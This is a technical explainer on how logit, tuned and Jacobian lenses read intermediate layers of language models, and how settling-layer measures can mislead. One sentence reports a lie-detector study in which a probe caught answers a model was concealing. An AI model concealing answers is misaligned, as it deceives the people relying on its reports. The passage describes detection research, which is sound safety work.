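Chen and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure matters. For each measure, they calculated the share of tokens in a model's written answer that settle in roughly the last 15% of layers, and correlated it with accuracy on two mathematics competitions. The correlations were 0.869 and 0.895 with JSD, but −0.698 and 0.409 with KL divergence, so the relationship changed sign on one competition.

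This result shows how fragile such findings can be, but it is weaker evidence against KL divergence than it looks. Each correlation is based on only five groups of answers. The comparison also used the same settings for both measures, although a threshold of 0.5 is much harder to meet for KL divergence than for JSD, as the toy model's middle layer shows. (The JSD values must be in bits, since Chen and colleagues also try a threshold of 0.75, which is above JSD's maximum in nats.) Flat early readouts should make KL divergence large, rather than artificially small as they suggest. If the model ends up certain of one token, an early readout spread evenly over a vocabulary of 201,000 tokens gives a KL divergence of 12.2 nats.

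### Prediction depth

An older version of the top-token rule is called "prediction depth", a term from Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur's *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), which studied image classifiers. At each layer, they found the 30 training images whose hidden states were nearest to that of the image being classified, and took the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the first layer where this label matches the network's final classification and keeps matching it at every later layer.

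Clear, typical pictures often had a prediction depth of zero, which means that when Baldock and colleagues compared the raw inputs, the nearest images already had the right label. Confusing or mislabelled pictures settled only at the end. Baldock and colleagues also trained 250 networks on different random parts of the data. Images with a small prediction depth tended to get the same class from most of the networks, were more often classified correctly, and had become stable earlier in training. But prediction depth is linked more closely to consistency than to correctness, since some images settled early on the same wrong class across many networks.

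Belrose and colleagues applied the measure to language models, defining prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. They tested it on Pythia 12B, which has 143 published training checkpoints. For each question in a set of multiple-choice tasks, they found the checkpoint from which the model's answer no longer changed. If prediction depth measures difficulty, the model's top prediction should settle in later layers for questions that take longer to learn.

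The choice of lens can matter as much as the settling rule. Prediction depth measured with the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer, had a positive rank correlation with learning time on all eleven tasks reported, from 0.156 to 0.660. With the plain logit lens, the correlation was nearly as high on some tasks and higher on three, but it was negative on two others, at −0.099 and −0.340.

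Both quantities measure when the model's own answer stops changing, whether or not it is correct, so "difficulty" has a narrow meaning here. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, Pythia 12B scored 21.4%, slightly worse than guessing, yet the correlation was still 0.498.

### Curves by depth in 2026

Recent papers mostly find that text models settle late, but how late depends on the rule. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) plots the median KL(final || layer) for five models on 500 yes-or-no questions. The median falls below 0.1 nats only in the last one to three layers. Hu used the top-token rule on text that the models generated themselves. In gpt-oss-20B, the median token settled at the 21st of 24 layers, and 85% of tokens settled in the last quarter of the network. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, only 33% did. That model tended to repeat itself, producing just 45 different tokens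 in one run of 2,048, so some of the difference may come from the text rather than the model.

Hu's figures come from runs in which the models always chose their most probable token, so the token that settles is also the one in the text. When a model samples at random, as chatbots usually do, the token it writes may not have ranked first at any layer.

Individual predictions may shift abruptly even though the mean KL curve in Hu's study falls gradually. If ten positions each dropped from 10 nats to zero in a single step, one at each of ten consecutive layers, their average would fall by a steady 1 nat per layer. A few extreme values can also distort the mean, because KL divergence has no upper limit. The distribution of settling layers over positions better shows what typically happens.

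*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the readouts of five Pythia models converge at between 61% and 90% of their depth, and later for rare tokens than for common ones. To check whether the plain lens caused the delay for rare tokens, the study repeated the analysis with tuned lenses. The delay remained in all five models, at 0.73 to 1.25 times its original size. The tuned lenses were trained only briefly, on random sequences of tokens, so the check is weaker than it could have been.

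Other researchers use the curves to compare model designs. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a memory where it can look up common short patterns. After the first layer, KL(final || layer) fell faster with the memory than without it and stayed lower at most depths. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that useful information appears earlier.

The curves alone can't establish that, because each model's readouts are compared with its own final distribution, and a flatter final distribution could also lower the curve. Removing a layer gives stronger evidence. A 23-layer model with the memory averaged 52.1% on five benchmarks, against 51.5% for the 24-layer model without it, although it did worse on two of the five.

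## When does the logit lens misread a layer?

A lens readout misleads when someone assumes the shortened network's prediction reflects everything the network has computed by that layer. The unembedding was trained to read only the last hidden state, and earlier states can differ from it in ways that the later layers handle but the unembedding does not. Most of these differences inflate the KL divergence and make the answer appear to settle too late, though a few can make it appear to settle too early.

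### Information in the wrong coordinates

Rotating the toy model's last hidden state by 90 degrees changes its readout from "Paris" at 0.86 to "Rome" at 0.96, although the rotation loses no information. This raises KL(final || layer) to 2.7 nats, compared with 0.92 for the middle layer, where "Rome" really was ahead. If a model stored its finished answer in this rotated form and rotated it back in the last layer, the KL curve would stay high almost to the end.

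To see how much coordinates change between layers, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of Pythia 12B's hidden states at every pair of layers. Covariance describes how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. They found that covariances differed more between layers that were further apart, which they call representational drift. They also found that the covariance often changes sharply at the final layer, the only layer whose coordinates are sure to fit the unembedding.

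The lens fails badly on some model families. When GPT-Neo-2.7B was given part of the abstract of the 2017 transformer paper, the lens produced no interpretable readouts before layer 21. This test used nostalgebraist's modified decoder, which keeps the model's last layer in the calculation. The lens also worked poorly on BLOOM and OPT-125M. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a model completes the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* with "worst". The plain lens shows the steps towards this answer only at layers 9 to 11, but a lens with a trained correction shows them six layers earlier.

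Drift does not always matter this much. *Surrogate Fidelity* repeated its analysis with trained lenses on 100 new prompts and found no sign that the choice of lens significantly affected its results, but it used only one training run per model.

Training a simple classifier, or probe, on the same hidden states can reveal drift. If the probe can detect information that the lens can't, the states hold that information in a form the lens doesn't decode. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) used this method on models that take in text, images and sound. In Baichuan-Omni-1.5, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and OmniVinci, the lens gave the correct answer almost no probability at any layer, while probes detected the misleading signal in test examples with 83 to 99% accuracy. The probes and the lens had different targets, so this shows that the states held relevant information but not that they held the answer.

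A powerful probe can also learn the task itself. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained small neural networks as probes to correct Gemma-2-2B's hidden states before decoding. At layer 5, the probe named the next item in sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" with 91% accuracy, while the plain lens scored zero. But on geography questions the probe reached 100%, while Gemma itself answered only 60.1% correctly. The probe must have learned some of the geography during its training, so its early success on sequences may not mean the model had an answer by layer 5.

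### A preference for some tokens whatever the text

A lens can also favour certain tokens regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues average a layer's readouts over many positions, do the same for the final distributions, and take the KL divergence between the two averages. Averaging tends to cancel errors that depend on the text, leaving mostly the constant preference. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the divergence between the average outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B was only 0.0068 bits.

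Each point on the KL curve, the mean of KL(final || layer), is at least as large as the bias over the same positions, because averaging distributions never increases the divergence between them. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the mean therefore can't fall below about 2.8 nats, regardless of what the model has computed by that layer.

Belrose and colleagues also see the bias as a reason not to treat the readouts as beliefs updated on evidence. A rational person can't predict which way new evidence will move their beliefs, but anyone who knows a layer's bias can predict that the tokens given too much probability at that layer will tend to lose it in later layers.

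In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that the plain lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers on Wikipedia text. Its top guesses in those layers mostly came from outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. They attribute this to the lens decoding early layers so poorly that its guesses come from the largest part of the vocabulary.

*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) suggests another reason. Macocco and colleagues gave eight models 50,000 Wikipedia passages and looked for coordinates of the last hidden state that were extreme on most passages. Pythia 12B has 36 such coordinates out of 5,120, and most of them are not extreme at earlier layers. When the researchers set all the other coordinates to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the passages. When they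 removed the 36 instead, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, and the model predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. Pythia therefore seems to add much of its bias toward common words at the end, where a lens on an earlier layer would miss it. Removing the extreme coordinates barely changed the accuracy of OPT-13B or Gemma-9B, so the effect is not universal.

A bias towards common words can make a model appear to settle on an answer at an earlier layer than it really does. Suppose a layer gives "the" a probability of 0.6 at every position. At a position where the final distribution gives "the" 0.8 and divides the rest in the same proportions as the layer does, the divergence is only 0.09 nats. The layer would count as settled there even with a threshold of 0.1 nats, although its readout does not depend on the text.

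Trained lenses are more prone to this than the plain one. Using a trained lens, Gupta and colleagues found that after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top guess was one of the ten most common tokens at more than 75% of positions. About a fifth of those guesses matched the final prediction. They also found that articles and similar words first reach the top at around layer 5 on average, compared with nearly layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. They interpret this as a sign that easier words need less computation, but some of the gap could arise because "the" is the default guess.

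An easy control is to compare each readout with the final distribution from an unrelated text. If that divergence is about as low as the one from the readout's own final distribution, the layer's apparent agreement comes from the bias. Subtracting the average readout is another option. With q̄ as the layer's average readout over many unrelated texts, the score

ln q(v) − ln q̄(v)

shows how much this particular text has raised token v. If "the" has a probability of 0.32 here and 0.30 on average, it scores 0.06. "Paris", at 0.02 here and 0.0001 on average, scores 5.3. These scores are useful for ranking tokens but don't form a distribution. To compute a KL divergence, one has to add the log of the model's average final distribution back in and apply softmax again, because otherwise the correction would also remove the model's legitimate preference for common words.

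It is also possible to estimate the common-word component without running any texts. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* works backwards from word frequencies to the hidden state that would produce them:

ĥ = ln(p̂) W⁺

where p̂ is the list of token frequencies and W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the transposed unembedding, which undoes the multiplication as nearly as possible. The paper then identifies the directions that most affect the scores of frequent tokens and filters them out. This improved vectors for comparing the meanings of texts, but the paper did not test it as a correction for the KL curve.

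### A few very large numbers

Normalisation divides every coordinate by the same amount, so one huge coordinate can shrink all the others. If the toy model's middle state gains a third number, 100, and becomes (1, 2, 100), the divisor rises from 1.58 to about 58. If the unembedding ignores the third number, the readout changes from (0.22, 0.78, 0.001) to (0.34, 0.36, 0.30), which is almost flat, with "Rome" still ahead. If the unembedding instead gives the third number a small weight of 0.1 for "the", then "the" ranks first for almost any values of the first two numbers.

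With only three tokens, flattening the readout happens to reduce its divergence from the final distribution, 0.92 nats to 0.64. In a real vocabulary, flattening usually increases the divergence, because a flat readout over many thousands of tokens is very far from a confident answer. A model that shrinks the large coordinate only near its last layers will therefore seem to settle on its answer there.

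The size of these coordinates varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) instead measures each coordinate's share of the variance. A single coordinate accounts for 59% in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the largest in OLMo-3-7B accounts for 1.4%. Variance is an imperfect measure of their effect, because a coordinate that is always 8,000 has no variance but still dominates the normalisation.

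Llama's outlier also depends on token position. It appears at the tokens of the user's request, but Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of it at the token where the model is about to answer. Readouts from the same layer of the same transcript can therefore be affected to very different degrees, so checking one position doesn't rule out the problem at others.

To check a readout, one can replace the largest coordinate with its average for that layer and decode again. If the top token or the divergence changes a lot, the readout depended on that coordinate. This tests only the lens, since the model's own computation may also depend on the coordinate.

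A common remedy for probes is to standardise the coordinates so that they all have the same spread. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), a classifier trained on standardised states of Gemma-3 recognised 73.5% of the answers the model was concealing, compared with 38.9% for a simpler method on the raw states. The plain lens can't use this remedy directly because its unembedding fits the original scale of each coordinate.

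OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 cause a different normalisation problem. They normalise the output of each attention and feedforward sublayer before adding it to the residual stream, so anyone who decodes these outputs separately has to include that step. Reblitz-Richardson at first left it out when adding up the sublayers' contributions to one direction in OLMo-3, and the total was 3.05 times the true value. With the step included, the total was 0.9999 times the true value. The original check missed the error because it only rejected totals that were too low. Decoding the whole hidden state avoids the problem, since the residual stream already contains the normalised outputs.

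### Concepts without a token of their own

A readout can contain only tokens, and many concepts have no single token. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several pieces. If the lens shows "photo", the hidden state could be about photoperiodism, photography or something else.

Gupta and colleagues found that this also affects when a model appears to settle on an answer. They used a trained lens on factual questions that the models answered correctly. In Pythia-6.9B, one-token answers first became the top prediction at about layer 15 on average, while the first token of a longer answer did so at about layer 25. They explain that the model has to prepare the whole answer before starting it, though longer names may also be rarer. In Llama3-8B, the lens sometimes showed a multiple-choice letter in lowercase well before the capital the model went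 on to write, so a rule that tracks only the capital would date the choice too late.

For answers of more than one token, *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, each decoded from the same layer at its own position. If "New" has a probability of 0.3 and "Zealand" has 0.5 after "New", the full name gets 0.15. This distinguishes New Zealand from New York, but the probability of "Zealand" is read at a position where "New" is already in the input, so it doesn't show whether the state before the answer held the full name.

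*Silent Dissent* (2026) instead looks up the rank of the first token of each content word in a name and keeps the best one. Names with more words are more likely to rank highly by chance, so a fair control is an unrelated name with the same number of words.

In multilingual models, the readout may also be in the wrong language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-70B the Dutch prompt "Ze telen hun eigen" ("They grow their own") and checked whether English equivalents such as "vegetables" appeared in the readouts before the Dutch word. It found this pattern most often in Gemma-2-27b, and less often in models trained on more languages, such as Aya-23-35B. In *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), English dominated the middle and upper layers of LLaMA2 even with Chinese input, while BLOOM showed a mixture of English, French, Spanish and German.

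This can have a large effect on the KL curve. Suppose a layer gives "vegetables" a probability of 0.6 and the Dutch "groenten" 0.001, while the final distribution gives "groenten" 0.9 and "vegetables" almost nothing. The divergence is about 6.0 nats, but counting the two words as one entry lowers it to 0.23. The larger figure correctly shows that the layer hasn't settled on the token, but it overstates how far the layer is from the final meaning.

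*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) uses a similar remedy, adding up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages and ignoring totals below 0.1. But its formula has no normalisation step, so a total of 0.1 may not be comparable across layers.

A readout can show English even when the model doesn't hold the concept in English. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) tracked the total probability of English function words, such as "the" and "of", when the target language was Norwegian Nynorsk. This probability rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. Function words have little content to translate, so this looks more like a default towards English text than an English version of the answer. Experiments that copied hidden states between prompts pointed to roughly the same layers, so the pattern probably isn't just an artefact of the lens.

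### Echoes of the input

If a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, each token's vector starts as that token's row of the matrix. In the toy model, "Paris" would start as (1, 0), which the lens decodes to "Paris" with a probability of 0.94 before any layer has run. The readout at that position should be a prediction of the next token, but it repeats the current one.

A shared matrix makes an echo possible, but the echo may not last. In GPT-2, the input token was no longer the top guess after the first layer. But in BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that it was often still the top guess in more than half the layers. Tokens rarely repeat immediately, so an echo usually keeps the KL curve high and makes the settling layer appear later than it is. In a phrase like "bye bye", however, the echo happens to match the right answer and can make the position look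 settled from the start.

Counting how often each layer's top guess matches the input token can reveal an echo. Removing that token from both distributions and rescaling the rest shows how much of the divergence it caused. Positions where the model does predict a repetition need separate treatment, because removing the token would remove the answer.

### Confidence that changes at the end

KL divergence depends on the model's confidence as well as how it ranks the candidate tokens, so late changes in confidence can keep it high until just before the final layer, even if the ranking was fixed much earlier.

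Multiplying all of a readout's logits by the same positive number can change its confidence but not the order of its tokens, so rescaling can separate differences in confidence from differences in order. Multiplying the logits of the hesitant readout (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) by 15.9 makes it identical to its final distribution, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), so their divergence was entirely due to confidence. For the toy model's "Rome" readout, the best multiplier, about 0.27, reduces the divergence only from 0.92 to 0.51 nats, because rescaling cannot put "Paris" ahead.

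Fitting one multiplier per layer on separate texts is better than fitting one for each position. A multiplier fitted to a position would use that position's final answer to correct the readout, which could hide real uncertainty.

Late changes can affect which word the model writes, not just its confidence. In Rana's study of forbidden words, for example, the last six of 28 layers were the only ones that differed clearly between prompts where the model obeyed the instruction and prompts where it failed. The extreme coordinates that Macocco and colleagues found also favour particular tokens, so a multiplier can't correct for them. Omitting the last few layers from the plot would remove these changes along with the harmless ones.

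### Testing the lens on a particular model

The most direct test of a lens is a set of prompts whose answers the model is known to get right. Billa built several such sets with one-token answers and recorded how often the plain lens put the right token first at each layer. The best results for arithmetic and geography were:

| Model | Layers | Arithmetic | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 0.686 at layer 23 | 0.284 at layer 25 |
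| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.995 at layer 29 | 0.680 at layer 25 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32 | 0.695 at layer 30 | 0.540 at layer 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.935 at layer 26 | 0.590 at layer 25 |

The plain lens can therefore read all four models, but only in their late layers. In each model, accuracy stayed at zero for the first 70 to 80% of the layers and then rose sharply. With trained lenses, the rise came two to five layers earlier, so drift explains only part of the delay. The rest could come from another failure of the lens, or the models may not produce the answer until that late.

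These figures include prompts that the models got wrong, which makes the lens look worse than it is. On the prompts that Gemma answered correctly, the lens scored between 0.47 and 0.95, depending on the type of question. On the prompts that Gemma got wrong, the lens scored at most 0.17.

The lens's score at the last layer also looks wrong. Billa numbers the layers from zero, so layer 25 is Gemma's last. The lens scored 28% on geography there, but it should have matched the model's own 60.1%. An implementation error, such as normalising twice, is a more likely cause than those Billa gives for such drops, which are the normalisation in some models and an unusual final layer in Gemma. An error of this kind would affect only the last layer, so the late rise in the other layers is probably real.

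A test set also needs a control for correct answers that occur by chance. Billa found that common tokens could produce 1 to 3% accuracy by chance, and so counted an answer as readable only when accuracy was above 10%. For their study of wrong answers, Ruscio and Thompson trained a probe on randomly assigned labels, and it still flagged 10.0 to 14.9% of the failures as readable, compared with 27.2 to 30.8% for the real probe. Their plain and trained lenses found roughly similar numbers of readable cases in each model, but often not the same ones. Both lenses flagged only 36 to 59% of the cases that either flagged. A lens can therefore give a reasonable overall rate but be unreliable for a single question.

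The logit lens may work for a model on text but fail on other inputs. *LatentLens* (2026) tested language models connected to image encoders and measured the share of image positions that gave an interpretable readout. With the plain lens, the share was 34.3% for OLMo-7B with the CLIP encoder, but only 7.1% for LLaMA3 with SigLIP. Trained lenses raised the LLaMA3 share to 8.9% and lowered the OLMo-7B share to 25.2%.

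## What do trained lenses correct, and what do they change?

The plain lens replaces everything that the later layers add with zero. Belrose and colleagues call this choice somewhat arbitrary, because the later layers may add a similar vector on every text, and the plain lens leaves that vector out. Their tuned lens puts a learned constant in its place. It also multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix that converts one layer's coordinates into the last layer's:

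p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Each layer has its own matrix A_ℓ and offset b_ℓ, but every layer uses the model's normalisation and unembedding. If A_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and b_ℓ is zero, the result is the plain lens.

The matrix and the offset make different kinds of correction. Suppose the toy model has computed its answer but stores it rotated by 90 degrees. A_ℓ can rotate the state back, which returns the readout to "Paris" at 0.86. Now suppose the middle state is (1, 2), as before, and the later layers add (5, 0) on every text. Setting b_ℓ to (5, 0) changes the middle readout from "Rome" at 0.78 to exactly the final distribution. The divergence drops to zero in both cases, but only the rotated state already held the answer. The offset adds "Paris" from outside the state, and would do so even if the text were about Italy.

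### How well the tuned lens predicts the output

Belrose and colleagues choose A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the average KL(final || layer). The target is the model's own output instead of the correct answer, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts absent from the model, the way Billa's probe learned geography. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each (about 66 million tokens) and fits every layer in under an hour on eight GPUs. Reusing the model's unembedding also keeps the maps small. For Pythia 12B, each layer's matrix has about 26 million entries, while a new unembedding would need about 250 million per layer.

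To test the tuned lens, the researchers measured how well it predicted the actual next token from each layer. On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, it made better predictions than the plain lens at every layer. Its layer-by-layer results also varied less between independently trained models. It worked on BLOOM, where the plain lens had failed, and it greatly reduced the constant preference for certain tokens in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

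A tuned lens fitted to one layer of Pythia 12B usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss. The loss was larger between layers whose hidden states had less similar covariances (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78), which supports the idea that the lens is correcting for drift. Lenses can also transfer between related models. Belrose and colleagues fitted a lens to LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, its predictions diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than those of a lens fitted to Vicuna, and on chat conversations the two lenses did not differ significantly. The same lens can therefore be used to compare a model before and after this kind of fine-tuning.

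Good predictions don't show that the lens relies on anything the model uses. Belrose and colleagues tested whether it does by erasing directions from the hidden state, replacing the state's component along each direction with its average value. They defined a direction's influence as the average KL divergence between the output before and after the erasure. They first found the direction with the most influence on the tuned lens, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. Then they erased the same directions in the model and ran the remaining layers.

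At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction influenced the lens strongly but the model only weakly. A second experiment, on Pythia 160M, replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from another text and checked whether the predictions of the lens and the model changed in the same way. At every layer, the changes in the tuned lens's predictions matched the model's somewhat better than the changes in the plain lens's predictions did.

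These tests show that the tuned lens draws on parts of the hidden state that affect the output. But the lens could be using those parts to predict a result the model hasn't computed yet, so the tokens it predicts may not describe what the state represents at that layer.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a lens that isn't trained to match the model's output. It identifies which words a small change to a hidden state would make more likely, rather than which output usually follows that state. The researchers work at Anthropic and ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

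The tool for this is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j says how much coordinate i of the last hidden state changes, per unit, when coordinate j of an earlier one increases very slightly. A change at one position can affect that position and all later ones. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages over these effects:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) ]

The average E runs over prompts, over source positions t and over every position t′ from t onwards. Gurnee and colleagues used one thousand passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. The readout then follows the usual steps:

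p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

With J_ℓ equal to the identity, this is the plain lens again. (For Sonnet 4.5 they actually took the derivatives of the state one layer before the last, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.)

In the toy model, the J-lens would undo the rotation as well as the tuned lens does, because the derivative of a rotation is that rotation. But it would not correct for later layers that always add (5, 0). A constant has a derivative of zero, so J_ℓ would be the identity and the readout would stay at "Rome".

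Averaging the Jacobian also affects what the lens shows. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the Jacobian of a nonlinear model depends on the prompt and the position. Suppose that adding a little of a "France" direction raises the score of "France" by 1 in every text, and raises the score of "Paris" by 4 in texts that ask for the capital but not elsewhere. In a text that asks for the capital, the Jacobian favours "Paris". But if only one text in ten asks for the capital, the averages are 1 for "France" and 0.4 for "Paris", so the lens puts "France" first. The lens therefore ranks tokens by a direction's average effect across texts, which can differ from its effect in the current text.

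*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, explains the difference from the tuned lens in similar terms. Fitting a map to the output captures anything that correlates with the current state, including results that later layers have not yet computed. A tiny change to the state mostly leaves that later processing unchanged, so its effect more closely reflects what the state contains now.

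### Three lenses on the same prompts

One prompt in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison requires the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. They sampled the lenses at 25 points and reported each layer's position as a percentage of the model's depth. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers. The plain lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before 58%. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards, and "Mars" appeared in some of its readouts at lower ranks.

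Someone using only the tuned lens would conclude that the model had determined the colour at 38%. Gurnee and colleagues describe the tuned lens as "too good at its job". They think it can predict early on what kind of token the answer will be, and that it then gives the most likely token of that kind at every layer.

To compare the lenses systematically, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known concept that does not appear in the prompt and is not the next word. The sets covered two-step questions, foreign-language prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhymes, misspelled words, and passages that suggest something without naming it. A lens got credit if the concept was among its k highest-ranked tokens at any layer. They combined the results for different values of k into a score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first.

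The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the plain lens by a modest margin on the two-step questions and the suggestive passages, and by a substantial one on the other four sets. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing from the suggestive passages or the rhymes. In those two sets, the lenses are applied where the next token is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token is unlikely to show the concept.

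This scoring is generous. A lens's top ten words across 25 layers can include up to 250 different words, and only one has to be right, with no penalty for the others. The score measures whether a known concept appears somewhere in the readouts, which is a much easier test than picking out the concept without knowing what to look for.

Each lens assigns every token a direction in the hidden state, which for the J-lens is that token's row of W_U J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues also removed the direction for the intermediate concept on the two-step questions. Removing the J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the direction from either of the other two lenses.

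In another test, they swapped one concept for another by measuring how much of each concept's direction the state contained and exchanging the two amounts, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. If the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a swap turns (1, 2) into (2, 1). In all three sizes of Claude that they tested, the model's top answer changed to the one implied by the new concept substantially more often with J-lens directions than with the others.

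The J-lens has some advantage here because its directions are derived from effects on the output. But those are effects on whether the model says the concept's own word, while the test measures a different word, such as "red" after a change to "Mars". The tests also don't contradict those of Belrose and colleagues, who looked for the directions that most influenced the tuned lens and didn't ask whether the one labelled "Mars" is how the model represents Mars.

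The ranking reverses when the measure is agreement with the model's own next-token distribution:

| Lens | Applied to the hidden state | How the map is found | KL from the final distribution | Recovery of known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | No fitting | In between through most of the network | Second |
| Tuned | A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ | Trained to match the output | Lowest at every depth | Worst |
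| J-lens | J_ℓ h_ℓ | Average of derivatives | Highest through most of the network | Best |

Gurnee and colleagues regard the high divergence of the J-lens as "a feature rather than a defect", because they didn't design the lens to predict the output.

### Four bands of layers

They also compared the lenses with each other, layer by layer, and found four ranges. The ranges' names come from global workspace theory, the neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the words in the J-lens play a similar functional role in Claude, but take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

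In the first third of the network, no two lenses agree and none gives meaningful readouts. The tuned lens still has the lowest divergence there, which Gurnee and colleagues traced to its offset b_ℓ, a constant that does not depend on the input. The tuned lens's directions for tokens are almost the same as the plain lens's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and when the researchers removed the offset, the divergence between the two lenses' readouts fell almost to zero. The matrix therefore had almost no effect in these layers. A constant offset probably also explains why Gupta and colleagues' trained lens ranks very common words first at most positions after a single layer.

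In the early workspace, from about 38% to 58%, the J-lens begins to recover intermediate concepts, while the plain lens mostly doesn't. In the late workspace, from about 62% to 92%, the plain lens starts to show the same concepts, and its readouts converge with those of the J-lens. The tuned lens still differs from both because it continues to give the eventual output.

In the last few layers, which Gurnee and colleagues call motor layers, all three lenses converge on the next token. In one experiment, they told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens gave "orange" as its top word over a range of layers, although the output contained nothing about fruit. It switched to "edly", which completes the word, only in the final layers.

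These boundaries could be artifacts of the lenses, so Gurnee and colleagues ran one test that doesn't need a lens. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions, using 40 sentences and 16 pairs of countries. In the early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the model onwards, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Something seems to change in Claude at that depth, but this test supports only one of the boundaries.

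### Why settling layers depend on the lens

The citrus experiment also shows that a J-lens could badly mislead someone looking for a settling layer. Copying the end of "crookedly" is a very easy prediction, but KL(final || layer) would stay high until the motor layers because the J-lens outputs "orange". The high KL would not be evidence that the model was unsure of its next token.

The tuned lens can err in the opposite direction, because its offset can produce the same readout for every text, one whose divergence always stays under the threshold. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) on half of all texts and (0.1, 0.9) on the other half, a lens that always outputs (0.5, 0.5) has a divergence of 0.37 nats on every text.

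In general, the best constant readout is the average final distribution p̄, and its mean divergence is

H(p̄) − mean H(p)

where H is entropy and p is the final distribution on each text. An offset can bring a lens close to this value without using the hidden state, so only a divergence below it suggests that the layer has contributed something.

The tuned lens can still help locate where a model settles on an answer, since its settling layers did track how long Pythia 12B had taken to learn a question. But those layers show where a fitted linear map can predict the output, which may be well before the model computes it. If one paper finds that answers settle 40% of the way through a model with a tuned lens, and another finds 85% for a different model with a plain lens, the gap may not reflect any difference between the models. A comparison needs the same kind of lens, fitted in the same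 way, and the same measure and threshold.

### Attempts to replicate the Jacobian lens

The reviewer and two collaborators had an advance draft of the paper and fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 passages. They made their own versions of the six prompt sets. The results for foreign-language prompts and misspellings replicated. Scores for suggestive passages were low, but the reviewer counts them as a success because related words ranked high. The results for arithmetic and rhymes did not replicate, and the reviewer thinks an error or a weaker model could explain this.

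On the two-step questions, changing the intermediate concept did change Qwen's answer, but changing the answer's own direction always worked better. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction, then swapping France for another country also swaps part of the answer, and the experiment gives little evidence about whether the model works in separate steps. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy. But in Claude's workspace layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked better than swapping the answer, which is hard to explain if the two directions are merely similar.

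Despite the mixed results, the reviewer accepts that models keep intermediate results in a shared form and that the J-lens can read some of them, but expects it to miss concepts and produce false positives. The reviewer also points out that versions of the J-lens that use only a position's effect on its own output did only slightly better than the plain lens on the six prompt sets, so most of the measured gain comes from including effects on later tokens rather than from correcting the coordinates. When Gurnee and colleagues inspected readouts by eye, however, they found the single-position version clearer in earlier layers.

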